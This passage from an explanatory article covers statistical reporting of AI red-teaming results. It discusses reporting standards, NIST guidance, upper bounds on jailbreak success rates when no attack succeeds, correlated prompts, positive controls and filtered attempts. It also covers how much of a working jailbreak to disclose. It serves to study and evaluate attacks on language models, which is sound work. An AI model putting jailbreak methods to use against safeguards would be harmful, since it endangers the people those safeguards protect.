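| Missing outputs | Required: indeterminate and missing results | Not listed, though developers must state which safeguards were active |

Neither standard is sufficient for reporting attacks. STARD has no item for inclusion probabilities, which a study needs if it samples some categories more heavily than others. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for benchmarks with fixed questions and warn that it is not sufficient for red teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model misbehave. A STREAM score also covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks.

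The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that NIST asks for confidence intervals or standard errors and for suitably qualified claims. These disclosures are useful, but an interval around the invented 34% would still miss the true rate by a wide margin.

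In February 2026, NIST followed with AI 800-3, on statistical models for evaluation. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. This addresses the first disclosure, because an author has to decide which of the two a percentage is meant to estimate.

In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes issued its own best practices for automated evaluations, which explicitly exclude red teaming and the interpretation of results (NAAIMES, 2026). The main AI guidance therefore largely leaves out attack success rates, although they are among the results most prone to selection bias.

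A checklist may also change little by itself. After the original STARD standard was published, studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* found a flow diagram in just 16 of 100 studies. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that fewer than a fifth of 114 radiology articles from 2015 and 2019 explained how they handled indeterminate results. *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* found that 106 studies adequately reported an average of 11.5 of 34 items and sub-items. Conferences and journals that want these counts will probably have to check for them before accepting a paper.

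### What zero successes support

Missing details matter especially when a report states that no attack succeeded. As in the best-of-many formula, *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the target rate. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, contains 520 prompts. For zero successes in 520 attempts, Kaur gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the success rate. The following figures from the same paper show how quickly the required sample grows as successes become rarer.

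| True success rate | Chance of zero successes in 520 attempts | Attempts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Kaur also asks how strongly zero successes favour one success rate over another twice as large. With 520 attempts, zero successes are about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. They are only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A few hundred prompts can therefore provide good evidence that a common failure has become less common, but almost no evidence that a rare one has.

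A single success can favour the lower rate. In 520 attempts, a 1% rate should produce about five successes and a 0.5% rate about three, so a single success is evidence for 0.5%. Kaur calculates that one success is stronger evidence than none only when the higher of the two rates is below about 0.13%.

These calculations count independent attempts, but prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 of them carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has made one independent attempt and would have to start over to make a second.

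A clean result also means little if the attack would have failed against an unsafe model too. Kaur recommends a positive control: running the attack on a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, failure is only 1.5 times as likely.

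Selection weakens a clean result further. If successes were a third as likely as failures to reach the analyst, the upper bound on the success rate for zero successes in 520 attempts would rise from 0.57% to 1.7%. If the provider answered 520 of 550 attempts and blocked the other 30, up to 5.5% of the attempts might have succeeded without the filter. Kaur proposes a reporting template for clean results, with lines for the unit of analysis, the exact counts and the correlation between prompts. A study of a commercial model should add a line for blocked or excluded attempts, which the template lacks.

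### Misuse, privacy and cost

Publishing everything about a successful attack could help people repeat it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends sending jailbreak methods securely to developers and government institutes and giving the public only a general description of the data and setup. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body review the sensitive details and add a statement to the published report.

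Detailed counts can also carry some risk. An attacker would learn where to start from a table showing that one named method works on 60% of requests about one weapon. Authors can replace the method's name with "method A", group the weapon with related topics and give the full table only to the developer. The total numbers of attempts, blocks and successes are of very little use to an attacker.

Studies of real conversations may expose users. Even without quotations, a count of one or two people in a category could identify someone. Readers may be able to recover an omitted count by subtracting the others from the total, so authors should merge the small category with another. The music publishers raised a similar objection in the lawsuit over Claude's logs.

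The time and computation that attacks require are a stronger argument against requiring large samples than against requiring full reporting. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets speed up research and that one common attack needs about 256,000 passes through a model for every prompt. They also cite a study in which 100 well-chosen questions were enough to closely estimate models' scores on a test of more than 15,000. But a team that can run only 50 prompts can still explain how it chose them. When a subset is undocumented, others must rerun earlier attacks to make a fair comparison.

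Kaur describes the template as largely a matter of reporting, but it includes a positive control and a comparison between test prompts and real use, which would be extra work for many teams. Teams should already have counts of attempts, blocks, technical errors, exclusions under each rule, scored outputs and successes in their records.

Authors can nearly always publish those totals and a sentence on how they chose the sample. For the invented study, the totals would be enough to replace 34% with 21% if the authors also reported finding no successes among the removed answers. Getting to 11.5% would require publishing only the counts for the two genres, not any prompts or answers.
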